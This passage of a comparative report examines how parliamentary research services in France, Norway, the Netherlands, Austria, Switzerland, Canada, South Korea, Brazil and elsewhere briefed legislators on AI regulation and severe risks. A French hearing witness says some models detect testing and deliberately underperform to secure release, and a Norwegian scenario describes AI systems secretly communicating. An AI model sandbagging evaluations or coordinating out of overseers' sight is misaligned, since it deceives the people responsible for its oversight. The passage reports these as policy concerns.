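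Some of the rapporteurs' claims are unreliable. In their summary, they write that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, needs 600 billion dollars in revenue to recover its investment. The figure appears to come from an investment firm's estimate of what the whole AI industry would need to earn to pay for its infrastructure. Narassiguin also told members that people who grew up with screens can concentrate for nine seconds on average, one second longer than a goldfish, a popular claim with no sound research behind it.

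### AI that exceeds human abilities

Both teams of rapporteurs started from public fear of AI. De Ganay and Gillot opened their summary with a letter of January 2015 that warned of AI's dangers and, in their view, brought AI into public debate. The last word of their title, "demystified", suggests how they wanted to respond. They opened their chapter on AI's consequences with the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov, who had written that robots were leading humanity to a future it could not yet clearly define. Seven years later, Sabatou and colleagues began with a "spectre" that feeds both irrational fears and excessive expectations.

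By 2024 the rapporteurs had heard from two pioneers of the technology behind modern AI, who disagreed about how quickly it would advance. Yann LeCun, who then worked for Meta, expected much smaller advances in the coming years and compared the search for further progress to digging until one hits granite. Yoshua Bengio thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive very soon.

Presenting this part of the report to the office, Narassiguin called AI that exceeds human abilities an "uncertain and distant" hypothesis. She considered the scaling laws, which predict how models improve as they grow, a fragile basis for it. She named LeCun as a sceptic and Elon Musk as one of those who fear an existential risk. She added that people with this fear often favour transhumanist solutions, such as merging people with machines.

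That description fits Musk, who owns a company that makes brain implants, but not Bengio. Members who heard only the presentation could easily have concluded that the concern came mainly from an eccentric businessman with a competing AI company. The full report does have a section on the international safety report that Bengio led.

The report's chapter on the subject, about 12 pages long, has a heading that mentions scenarios "à la Terminator". The rapporteurs reason that AGI is possible but not certain, so an existential risk from it is even less likely. This is correct, because a disaster that requires AGI cannot be more likely than AGI itself, but the argument leaves out the misuse of weaker models. The rapporteurs discuss large cyberattacks in a separate section, which lists malicious uses and possible responses. No heading in the report mentions biological or chemical weapons.

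The chapter sorts opinion into three camps. Techno-pessimists see an existential risk and want either a moratorium or transhumanism, moderate pessimists want preventive measures, and techno-optimists see no threat. The techno-pessimists get about five pages and the moderate pessimists about one. The opposite balance would serve legislators better, because preventive measures are what a parliament can vote for.

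When Piednoir asked about a moratorium on AI, Narassiguin called the idea "totally illusory", because any company in the world can invest in the technology. The deputy Joël Bruneau asked whether AI was still a tool if it could one day give itself orders. Narassiguin answered that it was still a tool for now, and that other risks were more urgent than existential ones.

### Eighteen recommendations from three parties

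The rapporteurs made 18 recommendations, five of them for the international AI summit that France was to host in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025:

1. Recognise that AI affects many areas of life, and give up the exclusive focus on risk that had prevailed since the British summit of 2023.
2. Put the global governance of AI, then divided among about ten projects, under the UN alone.
3. Begin work on broad international regulation that draws on the OECD and the EU.
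4. Announce a European AI programme with at least France, Germany, the Netherlands, Italy and Spain.
5. Give parliament a role in organising the summit, with a deputy and a senator on the steering committee.

The other recommendations concern French policy. The rapporteurs wanted a French or European industry covering every stage of AI production, from chips to applications. They also asked for AI training at every age, more public research, copyright reform, and data collections that reflect French-speaking cultures. Finally, they wanted to revive Confiance.ai, an inexpensive programme on trustworthy industrial AI that had ended in 2024.

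The recommendation's phrase "French or European" leaves a government that wants to follow it to choose between two positions. Narassiguin argued that only Europe as a whole was large enough for an independent industry and that France should look for niches, as the Dutch had done. Sabatou openly disagreed, saying that a country that had built high-speed trains and nuclear power stations could build its own AI. The choice involves a lot of money. France's Jean-Zay supercomputer was due to have 1,456 of Nvidia's advanced chips, while Musk's company xAI already had 100,000 in one installation.

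The report also shows in other ways that politicians wrote it. Two recommendations would give parliament more power, one on the summit's steering committee and the other by putting OPECST in charge of evaluating the government's AI policy. The second may well be a good idea, and a National Assembly committee had suggested something similar, but the members were recommending their own office. Sabatou also called the government's start-up policy elitist and unsuitable, and described the national AI strategy as a vehicle without a driver that followed the president's announcements. By then Tiegna, the only rapporteur from the president's party, had lost her seat. She might have accepted the criticism, since the national audit court had also found the strategy's results insufficient, but she would have had reason to argue about the wording.

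The clearest objection on severe risks came from Daniel Salmon, an ecologist senator, who worried that the first recommendation, to give up the exclusive focus on risk, would look like hiding the risks. Piednoir replied that the risks were real and that the report was balanced. Salmon still voted for the report, and the office adopted it unanimously. OPECST lists ten members as present, including the three rapporteurs, so the vote is weaker evidence of agreement between the parties than it sounds.

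A report negotiated by politicians has some advantages. Members of three parties that rarely agree signed the same long account of how AI works, so, as with TAB's reports, none of them can easily dismiss it later. They can also directly use what they learned. Piednoir, for example, was rapporteur for the higher education budget in the Senate, and his first vice-president followed the research budget in the National Assembly. The printed report includes the record of the discussion, so readers can see where the authors disagreed. Negotiation is riskier for findings that none of the negotiators wants to defend, as with AGI, where no rapporteur at the meeting argued Bengio's side.

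### The Paris summit and the hearing of 2026

OPECST adopted the report less than eleven weeks before the summit. Macron had already chosen the five themes, which included work and culture as well as trustworthy AI, and the government called the event an "action" summit, whereas the British had called theirs a "safety" summit. The rapporteurs' first recommendation therefore supported what the organisers were already doing. The countries that signed the final declaration did not adopt the rapporteurs' proposal for the UN or put AI governance under a single organisation, and the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign at all.

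Sabatou and Narassiguin returned to the subject at a public hearing on 2 April 2026. Viewers of the live broadcast could send in questions (OPECST, programme, 2026). According to the minutes (OPECST, *Compte rendu n° 222*, 2026), Piednoir said that some developments were arriving faster than the office had imagined. The hearing did not go through the 18 recommendations. One witness mentioned an advanced AI initiative supported by France, Germany and the European Commission. It resembles the European programme the rapporteurs had wanted, but nobody at the hearing credited them with it.

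Sabatou recalled LeCun's prediction about granite and Bengio's opposite prediction, and asked whether progress would slow down. The answers did not support LeCun's prediction. Patrick Pérez, who runs the French AI laboratory Kyutai, said that language models' progress over the past year was, in some fields, like going from primary school to university. Jean-Frédéric Gerbeau of Inria, the national computer science institute, said that in mathematics the models had gone from student level to researcher level. Neither claimed that this would lead to AGI, and Daniel Andler, a philosopher on OPECST's scientific council, warned that some layers of granite never break.

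Another witness, the computer vision specialist Jean Ponce, corrected the rapporteurs in person. They had written in their summary that private companies dominate AI research. Ponce said this was false for computer vision and robotics, though he agreed that universities struggle to get enough computing power for large language models. A rapporteur who is still in parliament can use such a correction in the next debate.

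Of the nine invited witnesses, Arthur Grimonpont of the Centre pour la sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a French AI safety organisation, gave the fullest account of severe risks. He described four: the manipulation of information, help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks on hospitals or power grids, and loss of control. He said some models can recognise that they are being tested and deliberately perform badly if a high score might prevent their release. He wanted governments to enforce existing EU law, attach safety conditions to public investment and negotiate a binding treaty modelled on the nuclear non-proliferation treaty.

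He also told members that, according to biosecurity experts, AI had already made a man-made pandemic five times as likely, and nobody questioned the figure. TAB's report a few months later was much more cautious and found no proof that AI makes biological weapons significantly easier to produce. An expert estimate and a laboratory trial are different kinds of evidence, and members who heard only the estimate could not tell how uncertain it was.

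Narassiguin then acknowledged that existential risks remained "very present" and that attention had shifted to more immediate ones, before asking about digital sovereignty. Near the end, Piednoir recalled a video that had made a strong impression on members in 2024, about an AI that goes to disastrous lengths to make paperclips. Grimonpont said CeSIA had helped to make it. Raja Chatila, a robotics researcher on the scientific council, objected that it showed what a stupid AI could do, and Piednoir agreed that it was a caricature. But the thought experiment is about a highly capable system with a badly chosen goal, a possibility that Bengio and others take seriously.

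## Norway, the Netherlands, Austria and Switzerland, and a joint European report

Researchers write the reports at the technology assessment institutes of Norway, the Netherlands, Austria and Switzerland, and they write for the public as well as for parliament. This can give them more freedom than Germany's TAB or France's OPECST to take up subjects no committee has requested. In December 2025 the Norwegian institute published a report on superintelligence.

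### Norway: who would control superintelligence?

The Norwegian Board of Technology (Teknologirådet) informs the Storting, Norway's parliament, and encourages public debate. Its *Tech trends for the Storting 2026* (2026) is one of the reports it writes for members every year. The board produced the superintelligence report with Norway's human rights institution. It was their fourth joint report in four years, and its preface mentions no request from the Storting.

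Teknologirådet (2025) and its partner asked how superintelligence might affect human rights in 2030, depending on who controlled it. They wrote a short story about each of four possibilities and examined which rights would be at risk.

| Who has control | What happens to human rights |
|---|---|
| Companies | People's rights depend in practice on contracts and markets. |
| States | Public services may improve, but surveillance spreads and parliament and the courts struggle to restrain the government. |
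| Global institutions | International rules limit the worst dangers, and democracies can protect rights much as they do today. |
| Nobody | Power replaces law, and states can no longer protect their citizens. |

The legal argument is the strongest part of the report. Human rights treaties give people rights against the states that sign them. Companies don't sign these treaties, so citizens would have a weaker claim against a company whose AI ran essential services than against a government. Even when a government uses AI, judges cannot properly review a decision that nobody understands. The report quotes a 2022 judgment in which the EU's highest court warned that it "might be impossible to understand" why a program had flagged somebody. The warning concerns software of a kind already in use, so a member of parliament can raise the point without believing in superintelligence.

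In the story about global control, American and Chinese intelligence services discover that their countries' AI systems have begun communicating with each other. Frightened, the great powers agree to roll back their most advanced models. They also forbid AI systems to change their own code or take over military equipment without human involvement. Norway sends an AI ambassador to the talks and works with its neighbours on a "social democratic superintelligence". This is the most hopeful of the four stories, but it depends on governments noticing in time that they have lost control and still being able to regain it.

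The stories about companies and states assume that whoever owns a superintelligent system can make it do what they want. Whether anyone could is one of the main disputes about severe risks. The report's background chapter on this dispute cites Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligence to kill everyone, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think AI will spread slowly, like earlier technologies, and remain manageable. It also cites Yoshua Bengio, who wants researchers to build AI for scientific work instead of autonomous agents. The chapter adds that alarming stories attract political attention but exaggerate how mature the technology is, and that both critics and companies looking for money use them. A member would learn far more about the disagreement from this chapter than from POST's explainer.

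Some of the report's details need checking before members quote them. The report attributes the 2023 statement on extinction risk to a separate, earlier open letter that called for a pause in AI training. It also says that 2,778 AI researchers gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at most tasks by 2047, but the survey question was about every task. It puts Elon Musk's planned Grok 5 model at about six million parameters, although GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020.

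The key conclusions of *Superintelligence, power and human rights*, the Norwegian Board of Technology's English summary, are very general. They call for international cooperation, transparency, a wider distribution of power and effective enforcement, but propose no particular law, so a member of the Storting who agreed with all of them would still have to work out what to ask the government for. The board has announced a project on what artificial general intelligence could mean for Norway, which may lead to more specific advice.

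### The Netherlands: a call for restraint

The Rathenau Instituut advises the Dutch parliament but also works for ministries. An evaluation committee urged it to be less modest and take clearer positions in public debate (Rathenau Instituut, 2024). In 2023 the institute introduced the "scan", a format meant to show at a glance which social questions a new technology raises.

The Dutch interior ministry asked the Rathenau Instituut for a scan of generative AI, which came out on 6 December 2023. The researchers were to find out what the technology could do, which public values it put at risk and what politicians could do about it. They reviewed the literature, held workshops and interviewed policymakers and experts, according to the English edition, *Generative AI* (2024).

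The Rathenau Instituut's *Generatieve AI* (2023), originally published in Dutch, concludes that generative AI worsens familiar problems such as discrimination and poor security, and adds new ones concerning intellectual property and human development. It also examines who benefits from these systems and who or what is harmed, including creative workers and the environment. It warns that the growing power of a few technology companies could leave democracies less able to steer digital technology in many areas of life.

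The institute wanted the government to review and tighten its policies. It saw a real possibility that these policies, including the coming AI Act, would not be enough, according to Security Management's *Risico's van generatieve AI vereisen terughoudendheid in gebruik*. It also told organisations, companies and citizens to consider whether they could use generative AI responsibly. Negotiators agreed on the AI Act three days later, so its rules for general-purpose models were still unsettled when the institute assessed it.

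The web introduction to the Rathenau Instituut's scan *Generative AI* says that some experts see a threat to humanity's survival, while others think this is exaggerated or consider biased and incorrect output more important. It does not name the experts or give their reasons.

Six weeks after the scan, the government published its own vision on generative AI. The Dutch government's *Cover letter for the (government-wide) vision on generative AI* (2024) describes it as a response to a motion that the House of Representatives had passed by a large majority in April 2023, eight months before the scan appeared, so the scan was not the reason for the vision. Computer Weekly's *Netherlands formulates vision to address risks of GenAI* presents the two together, and the interior ministry was behind both, so its officials presumably knew the institute's findings.

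The Dutch government's *The government-wide vision on generative AI of the Netherlands* (2024) has six lines of action, among them new legislation, closer monitoring and strong supervision, which fit the institute's advice. Another is innovation, and the Dutch government (2024) announced 13.5 million euros for GPT-NL, an open Dutch language model, and 204.5 million for a programme on Dutch AI. Developing a national model in line with public values may reduce the power of foreign companies, but it also means investing in a technology that the institute wanted people to use with restraint.

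The government was more cautious about using generative AI in its own offices. In a letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, it encouraged experiments but required a separate risk analysis before each use. This resembles the institute's advice that organisations first ask whether they can use the technology responsibly. Officials already had much the same reason for caution under privacy law, so it is hard to tell how much the scan contributed.

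### Austria: a watch list for members

The Austrian parliament commissions reports on emerging technologies from the Institute of Technology Assessment (ITA) at the Austrian Academy of Sciences, and an advisory group of members discusses the institute's work. The reports are meant to give members early notice of developments that may need political action.

Fischer, Frey and colleagues wrote the May 2026 edition of *Foresight und Technikfolgenabschätzung*. Some of them work at the Karlsruhe institute that runs TAB, including Harald König, who examined AI and biological weapons for the Bundestag. The team first lists possible subjects by searching journals, conference papers and trend reports, partly with software. It then compares the list with parliament's expected agenda for the next 6 to 18 months and chooses six subjects at a workshop. It lacks the resources for its own research, such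 as patent analyses or large surveys.

One of the six subjects in May 2026 was AI and the labour market. The authors found that forecasts were uncertain, but researchers saw risks mainly in skilled service jobs. Workers who leave tasks to AI may lose their skills, and first jobs may become harder to get. Women could suffer more than men. The authors recommend training, social policy and measures to share the gains and losses more fairly.

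The same edition updates twelve older chapters, including one on generative AI and democracy and one on chatbots as a remedy for loneliness. None of the six new chapters is about severe risks from AI. The selection criteria make such a chapter unlikely. A subject should have a specific connection to Austria, and frontier AI comes from companies abroad. The team must also consider the development realistic, and many experts doubt that superintelligence will ever exist.

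Fischer and colleagues partly make up for this by looking at what other parliaments' advisers have written. They found 67 reports and policy briefs in EPTA's database for the six months to April 2026 and recommended twelve to the parliament, including the Norwegian report on superintelligence. The parliament can order a short version adapted to Austria. This takes little work and covers subjects that a small country might not study by itself, but someone in parliament must first choose a report from a table at the end of a 124-page document.

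According to the Austrian chapter of EPTA's *Artificial Intelligence and Democracy* (2024), ITA advised parliament in May 2023 to look into generative AI's effects on politics. Parliament acted on this advice in spring 2024 by commissioning a study from the institute. The interim report, which the members' advisory group discussed in July, found that deepfakes and similar applications could quickly change the conditions for democratic decisions, and that lasting harm to democracy could not be ruled out.

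An earlier case took longer. ITA briefed parliament on deepfakes in 2018, and at parliament's request a working party of several ministries delivered an action plan in 2022. Two ITA researchers wrote the chapter that reports both cases, so they were describing their own institute's success. But they give dates and documents that others can check, which STOA does not do for its claims about the AI Act.

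### Switzerland: preparing for deepfakes

TA-SWISS, part of the Swiss Academies of Arts and Sciences, advises the federal parliament and government and informs the public. In its contribution to EPTA's report, it recommended that all Swiss organisations and public institutions prepare contingency plans for harmful deepfakes.

Swiss politics offers some reasons for this advice. Several parties agreed to declare all their uses of AI in campaigns and not to discredit opponents with deepfakes, but two large parties did not. Such an agreement also doesn't bind foreign governments or anonymous users. A plan at least settles in advance who checks a suspicious video and who tells the public, which matters if a fake appears the night before a vote.

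The technology can also help candidates. A Swiss member of parliament with a speech impairment used synthetic speech in videos about his values and programme. A general ban on artificial voices in campaigns would also have prohibited this use.

### Nineteen offices on AI and democracy

The Norwegian Board of Technology held EPTA's presidency in 2024 and organised the joint report. The report followed EPTA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence. Opportunities, Risks and Policy Challenges* (2023), which the Catalan parliament's science advisers had coordinated. Nineteen members and associates, including the US Government Accountability Office and an office in Japan, each wrote a chapter.

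The offices all worked from the same template, which covered AI in political campaigns and public debate, AI in parliaments and the public sector, and the democratic control of AI. On each topic, they were asked three questions: what was happening in their country, what its authorities were doing, and what the office itself had found. Three editors at the Norwegian board then wrote a 14-page summary for policymakers, which the board presented to representatives of 27 parliaments in Oslo on 21 October 2024.

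The offices agreed that they had seen no systematic use of AI to influence elections and no lasting effect. But they thought it was too early to call the fears exaggerated, because much AI content circulates in closed chat groups that researchers can't see. They also warned that too much talk of disinformation could itself damage public trust. They reported that most authorities still used AI for simple tasks such as transcribing speeches, and that few let it make decisions about people. Most countries had guidelines on AI in parliament or government, which encouraged labelling, human oversight and the secure use of data.

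Governments disagreed more about what the state should do. The Dutch government thought it should not label or refute disinformation for its citizens, while Sweden had set up an agency to counter foreign influence campaigns. Spain planned to make some deepfakes a crime. France required parties to disclose their use of AI in communications.

Public offices also had very different rules. In principle, Dutch officials could not use ChatGPT, because it had not been shown to comply with the law. Staff of the Austrian parliament used it to write code, and the Danish parliament was building its own language model. Luxembourg's parliament adopted a charter under which the main purpose of AI must never be to replace human workers.

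The summary gives more examples than recommendations on democratic control. It supports international scrutiny of AI through a UN scientific panel and the EU's AI Office, similar to the scrutiny of climate science. It also calls for countries to secure stable access to data, computing power and suitable models, and to find new ways to pay the owners of training data. According to the summary, if energy, communications and water systems come to rely on AI, they will largely have to run on domestic models for security reasons.

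The summary thus treats democratic control largely as national control, though the two can be very different. A government that relies on a domestic company's model is safer from foreign pressure, but voters may have no more say over that company than over OpenAI. The summary gives only two examples of parliaments organising their own work on AI governance. A Polish subcommittee on AI had met eight times since 2023, and Lithuania's Committee for the Future had a working group looking for gaps in the law.

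The joint report says little about severe risks. The editors mention the Bletchley Park summit and the British, American and Japanese AI safety institutes, and write that researchers struggle to predict what AI will be able to do. They do not explain the fear of AI-assisted weapons or loss of control that led governments to create such institutes. The template made this omission likely because none of its nine questions asked specifically about these dangers.

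### What a joint report can establish

A member of parliament can use the joint report to find a policy used elsewhere and ask a minister why it would not work at home. The common template makes this easier than it would be with 19 separate studies. The report also describes failures, such as an Austrian job centre's chatbot that gave young adults gendered career advice.

The joint report cannot show how common a practice is, because the contributing offices did not investigate the subject equally thoroughly. The American office wrote that it had not assessed AI in campaigns, and listed four bills in Congress. The Austrian office answered before its country's election campaign had ended, and relied on a few press articles. The summary reports that nobody has observed systematic interference, but some contributors could not have observed it.

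The agreement between the 19 chapters is also less impressive than it looks, because 14 of them cover the EU, its member states or a region within one, where the AI Act and the EU's privacy law apply. If these authorities all favour labels for AI content, they may simply be preparing for the same law.

The report also does not test whether policies work. According to the summary, a French language model has cut the time for sorting and summarising amendments from 6–10 hours to 15 minutes. The summary does not give the number of mistakes the model makes, which a parliament would need to know before buying something similar.

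Condensing so many chapters can also introduce errors. A computer in Jülich, Germany, was to be the first in Europe to perform more than a quintillion operations per second, but the editors write that it would be the first in the world. An American machine had done so in 2022. The editors also write that the World Economic Forum ranks disinformation as the world's most severe risk, without saying that this ranking covers only the next two years. Over ten years, the forum's respondents ranked extreme weather first.

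### EPTA's 2026 conference

The main subject of EPTA's conference in Athens on 2 and 3 November 2026 was urban transport, not AI. EPTA's *Sustainable Urban Mobility. Policies, Implementation and Societal Impact* lists the questions for that year's country reports, and none of them is about AI.

Individual offices are still starting new work on AI. EPTA's list of its members' new projects includes a German study of the potential and risks of AI agents, a subject that was not in TAB's programme at the end of 2025. It also includes a German project on using AI to process legal rules and a Dutch project on digital autonomy.

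## Canada, South Korea, Brazil and other parliaments outside Europe

Canada, South Korea and Brazil each had a general AI bill before parliament between 2022 and 2026, so their research staff faced much the same task as EPRS did with the EU's AI Act. Canada's Library of Parliament explains bills, while South Korea's National Assembly divides the work among several offices and Brazil's legislative consultants can also help write the bills.

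| Parliament | Bill | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Bill C-27, introduced in June 2022 | Lapsed in January 2025 |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act, merged from 19 bills | Passed in December 2024, in force since January 2026 |
| Brazil | Bill 2338/2023 | Passed by the Senate in 2024, still in the Chamber of Deputies in June 2026 |

### Canada: a summary written before ChatGPT

Canada's Library of Parliament serves the House of Commons and the Senate. Its analysts support committees, answer members' questions in confidence and write public summaries of bills.

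The government introduced Bill C-27 on 16 June 2022, and the Library published its summary 26 days later, much faster than EPRS had produced its first briefing on the EU's AI Act. The bill contained two privacy laws and the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which *Legislative Summary of Bill C-27* (Charland, Savoie and van den Berg, 2022) explains section by section. Charland and colleagues all worked in the Library's division for economics, resources and international affairs.

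The proposed act would have required a company to check first whether its AI system was "high-impact", using criteria that the government would set later by regulation. If it was, the company would have had to identify, assess and reduce the risks of harm or biased results, and check that its precautions worked. It would also have had to publish a plain-language description of the system and tell the minister if the system caused, or was likely to cause, "material harm".

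The minister could demand records, order an audit at the company's expense and require the company to carry out measures in response. If a high-impact system created a serious risk of imminent harm, the minister could order the company to stop using it or offering it to others. Someone who knowingly or recklessly released a system likely to cause serious physical or psychological harm would commit a crime if that harm happened. A company could face a fine of up to 25 million Canadian dollars or 5% of its worldwide revenue, whichever was higher, and an individual could go to prison for almost five years.

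These powers could have been useful against a dangerous frontier model, but the summary also contains three reasons to doubt it. The bill defined harm as injury, property damage or economic loss to an individual. An attack on a hospital's computers would count because it would injure individual patients, but damage to elections or public trust would be much harder to include. The bill also left "serious harm" undefined. Finally, the criteria for high-impact systems did not exist yet, so nobody could tell whether a large language model would be covered.

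Charland and colleagues report the definition of harm, the missing definition and the reliance on later regulations, but do not discuss what these would mean in practice. Their chapter on the proposed act does not mention AI help with weapons, major cyberattacks or loss of human control. They do note that the act would not apply to government institutions, or to products and services under the control of the defence minister or the heads of the intelligence services. A member worried about military AI would have learned from this that the bill did not deal with it.

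The paper is more critical on privacy, where it quotes the Privacy Commissioner's objections to an earlier version of the bill. Its chapter on AI quotes no critics. The earlier version had not contained an AI law, so less than four weeks after the new bill was introduced, there was little published criticism to draw on.

ChatGPT came out four months after the summary, and the House of Commons sent the bill to committee in April 2023. The Library can revise its summaries, but in May 2025 it still listed the July 2022 edition as further reading. For most of the time the bill was before Parliament, the public summary therefore didn't reflect the current debate. Committee members may have had newer advice, because Library analysts also write them briefing notes, which are normally confidential.

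### The Canadian amendments

The minister proposed amendments to the bill in a letter of 28 November 2023 to the House industry committee, published by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2023). The amendments would have added duties for general-purpose AI systems. They would also have put a list of high-impact uses into the law itself, which would have addressed one of the uncertainties in the Library's summary.

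The minister credited the amendments to feedback from stakeholders and from opposition members in the second reading debate. An opposition member may have learned from the summary that the criteria were missing, but could also have learned it from the bill itself or from the many lawyers and campaigners who complained about it. The amendments are therefore poor evidence that the Library had any influence.

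They never became law because the bill was still in committee (openparliament.ca, *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022*, 2022) when it lapsed with the prorogation of Parliament on 6 January 2025.

### The Library's later work on AI

The Library has since returned to AI in short articles on its HillNotes site. In one, *Privacy and Artificial Intelligence in Canada* (2025), Alexandra Savoie, who co-wrote the bill summary, explains that neither of Canada's two main federal privacy laws, from 1983 and 2000, mentions AI, though both apply when an AI system uses personal information.

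Her most useful point for a member is that the Privacy Commissioner cannot investigate a federal institution that ignores the government's rules on its own automated systems. Under these rules, institutions must rate the likely impact of a system that makes or assists decisions about people. Depending on the rating, they may have to arrange a peer review, keep a human involved or get approval from the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees government administration. The Commissioner cannot investigate breaches because the rules are a directive, not obligations under the Privacy Act. The failed AI law, which applied only to the private sector, would not have closed this gap.

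The Library's HillNotes article *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (October 2025) explains that a new exception allowing companies to analyse protected works would have to take account of six factors from an earlier court decision, including the purpose of the use, the amount copied and the effect on the original work. It gives members this legal test and leaves the choice to them, whereas Lucchi had recommended a specific system to the European Parliament's legal affairs committee that summer.

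Neither article is about severe risks, and two short papers on privacy and copyright cannot show that the Library has ignored them elsewhere.

Its analysts also contribute to committee reports. The Standing Senate Committee on Social Affairs, Science and Technology lists three of them in its report on AI in Canada, which came from a study the Senate authorised on 2 October 2025. The House's Standing Committee on Canadian Heritage names two in its report on AI and the creative industries.

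The lists do not show what the analysts did, but a remark in the Senate committee suggests it. At the meeting where the committee began its AI study, a senator thanked the Library's analysts, who had had to "draft the report" on another subject at very short notice, according to the Senate of Canada transcript. If they worked the same way on AI, they wrote much of the text and the senators decided what to keep, though readers of the published report cannot tell the analysts' work from the senators'.

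### South Korea: nineteen bills and one fact book

South Korea's National Assembly Library collects information and publishes short introductions to current subjects. The separate National Assembly Research Service, founded in 2007, analyses policy and answers members' questions. Expert staff attached to each committee review the bills that come before it.

A search found no papers on the AI Basic Act, from before or after the vote, by the Research Service, the most obvious source of advice on it. The service publishes mainly in Korean and answers many questions privately, so its advice to members on severe risks is unknown and may have been extensive.

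The National Assembly Library published *초거대 AI 한눈에 보기* ("Hyperscale AI at a glance"), an introduction to large AI models, on 13 November 2023, thirteen months before the act passed. It belongs to a series of fact books on timely subjects and carries a disclaimer distinguishing its contents from the library's own position.

Its foreword begins with ChatGPT, which reached 100 million monthly users within two months, and quotes Bill Gates's view that such technology is as fundamental as the personal computer, the internet and the mobile phone. It then describes problems that had already appeared: convincing falsehoods, breaches of privacy and copyright, and use by cybercriminals. It also mentions concern about dangers that nobody can predict, but doesn't suggest there what they might be. Of the problems it names, cybercrime comes closest to a severe risk, though using a chatbot to write better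 phishing emails is much less serious than attacking the power grid.

The foreword also describes countries as competing to lead a new global order in AI, with the United States focused on promoting the technology. The act that followed has a similar dual purpose. According to the Ministry of Science and ICT (2024), it provides government support for research, training data and data centres, and establishes a basis for trust in high-impact and generative AI. It also gives a legal basis to a national AI commission and an AI safety institute.

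*AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024), a note by the Korean law firm Shin & Kim, explains that the act merged 19 bills: five from members of the governing party, twelve from the opposition and two from both. All had been introduced since the new Assembly's term began at the end of May 2024, and the plenary passed the merged text on 26 December. Someone had to work out within seven months where the 19 texts agreed and where they conflicted. Parliamentary staff do this sort of work well, but the published law does not show who did it.

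The part of the act that comes closest to addressing severe risks covers AI systems trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Operators must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout these systems' lifetimes. The EU's AI Act uses a similar threshold.

The act took effect on 22 January 2026, the date given by CCIA (2025), an American technology industry association, in its comments on the draft rules. Lawmakers had already amended it. The version in the database of the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) dates from 20 January and has a presidential council on AI strategy instead of the national AI commission the ministry had described. The election of a new president in June 2025 probably explains this change better than any briefing would.

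### Brazil: consultants who can write the bill

Brazil's Senate and Chamber of Deputies each employ legislative consultants, permanent officials who specialise by subject. Like researchers elsewhere, they write studies and answer questions, but a senator or deputy can also ask them to draft a bill, an amendment or the opinion that a rapporteur presents to a committee. The member signs the text, which usually does not name the consultant.

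This makes their part in Bill 2338/2023 hard to establish. The best-documented drafters are the members of a commission of legal experts set up by the Senate. In his Senate report, the rapporteur writes that the bill, introduced by Senator Rodrigo Pacheco, drew heavily on the commission's draft. A temporary committee then examined the bill together with other AI bills, including one from 2019 and one from 2020, and wrote a substitute text.

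Senators were still proposing changes on 10 December 2024, the day of the vote. In the Senado Federal's official record, the committee's substitute is amendment 199, and the last amendments received that day are 241 and 242. Consultants probably drafted some of these amendments, since that is part of their job, but the record lists only the senators' names. The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber on 17 March 2025.

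The Senate's version addresses at least one severe risk directly by prohibiting AI in autonomous weapons. It also sets stricter rules for high-risk uses, such as self-driving vehicles, medical diagnosis and recruitment. The public documents do not make clear whether a consultant, a legal expert or a senator first suggested the weapons ban.

In the Chamber, the bill went to a special committee with seats for 33 full members and 33 alternates (Câmara dos Deputados, *Ato da Presidência*, 2025). The committee held 12 public hearings between 20 May and 30 September 2025. Data Privacy Brasil (2025), a civil society organisation with its own interest in data protection, compiled the outside speakers' contributions into a report that could give deputies an overview of the main topics and debates.

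Carneiro and Fernandes, the Chamber's in-house consultants on science, computing and telecommunications, summarised a seminar that the committee held in Fortaleza on 24 November 2025. Their six-page paper is in Portuguese, and a disclaimer makes them solely responsible for it.

The paper summarises the seminar speaker by speaker. A representative of IBM wanted rules based on the risk of each use, with clear responsibility for every company in the supply chain. André Lucas Fernandes, of a coalition of digital rights groups, told critics that the bill was more flexible than the European model, and he wanted a vote before the 2026 election year brought more lobbying. Júlio Araújo, a linguist, objected that the bill put "the human person" at its centre without saying which people it meant. He wanted impact assessments to break down their data by race, gender and territory, because he thought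 discrimination would otherwise stay invisible.

Several speakers worried about the water and electricity that data centres use. A trade union lawyer said article 58 would leave unions to deal with job losses through collective bargaining. Another speaker warned that AI could interpret and steer people's choices, including their votes.

Carneiro and Fernandes report all this without judging who was right. No speaker in their summary discusses biological weapons, major cyberattacks or loss of control over advanced AI. The consultants were asked to summarise a seminar, so they could hardly add a risk that nobody had raised there. They may have covered such risks in other papers or in private answers to deputies.

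In May 2026 the Chamber's rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, said he would remove the risk classes from the bill and let regulators decide which systems are high-risk, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Relator do projeto de IA propõe deixar classificação de risco de sistemas*. He argued that a technology may be dangerous when new and much safer once people have tested and controlled it. Risk classification was the main question of the bill's design, and no speaker in the consultants' summary of the Fortaleza seminar had asked for this change.

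Ribeiro's plan has an advantage for frontier AI, because a regulator can add a new danger to the rules faster than Congress can amend a law. But deputies would vote without knowing which systems the strict rules will cover, the same problem Canadian members had with Bill C-27. His reported remarks do not make clear whether the ban on autonomous weapons would remain.

The vote was delayed. In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out a vote that week and wanted to reach an understanding with the Senate first, while Ribeiro was still writing his report (Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento* (2026)). If the Chamber changes the bill, it must go back to the Senate.

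### Japan, Australia and Chile

The research bureau of Japan's National Diet Library works for members of both houses. In March 2018 it published a collection of papers on AI, robots and employment as part of a series on science and technology. The collection predates ChatGPT by more than four years, so it does not show what the bureau has since told members about frontier AI. Japan also contributed to EPTA's 2024 report on AI and democracy.

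Australia's Parliamentary Library explains bills in papers called Bills Digests. One from 2024 covers a bill against sharing sexual deepfakes without the consent of the person shown. The bill addresses a harm to individuals through a specific criminal law, so a discussion of severe AI risks would have been out of place in the digest.

Advisers at Chile's Library of Congress write for both chambers, mostly in Spanish and often at the request of a particular member or committee. Chile's government sent Congress a general AI bill in May 2024, so the advisers have very likely been asked about it. A search found no dated paper of theirs on AI, and their view of severe risks is unknown.

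### Explaining a bill and helping to write it

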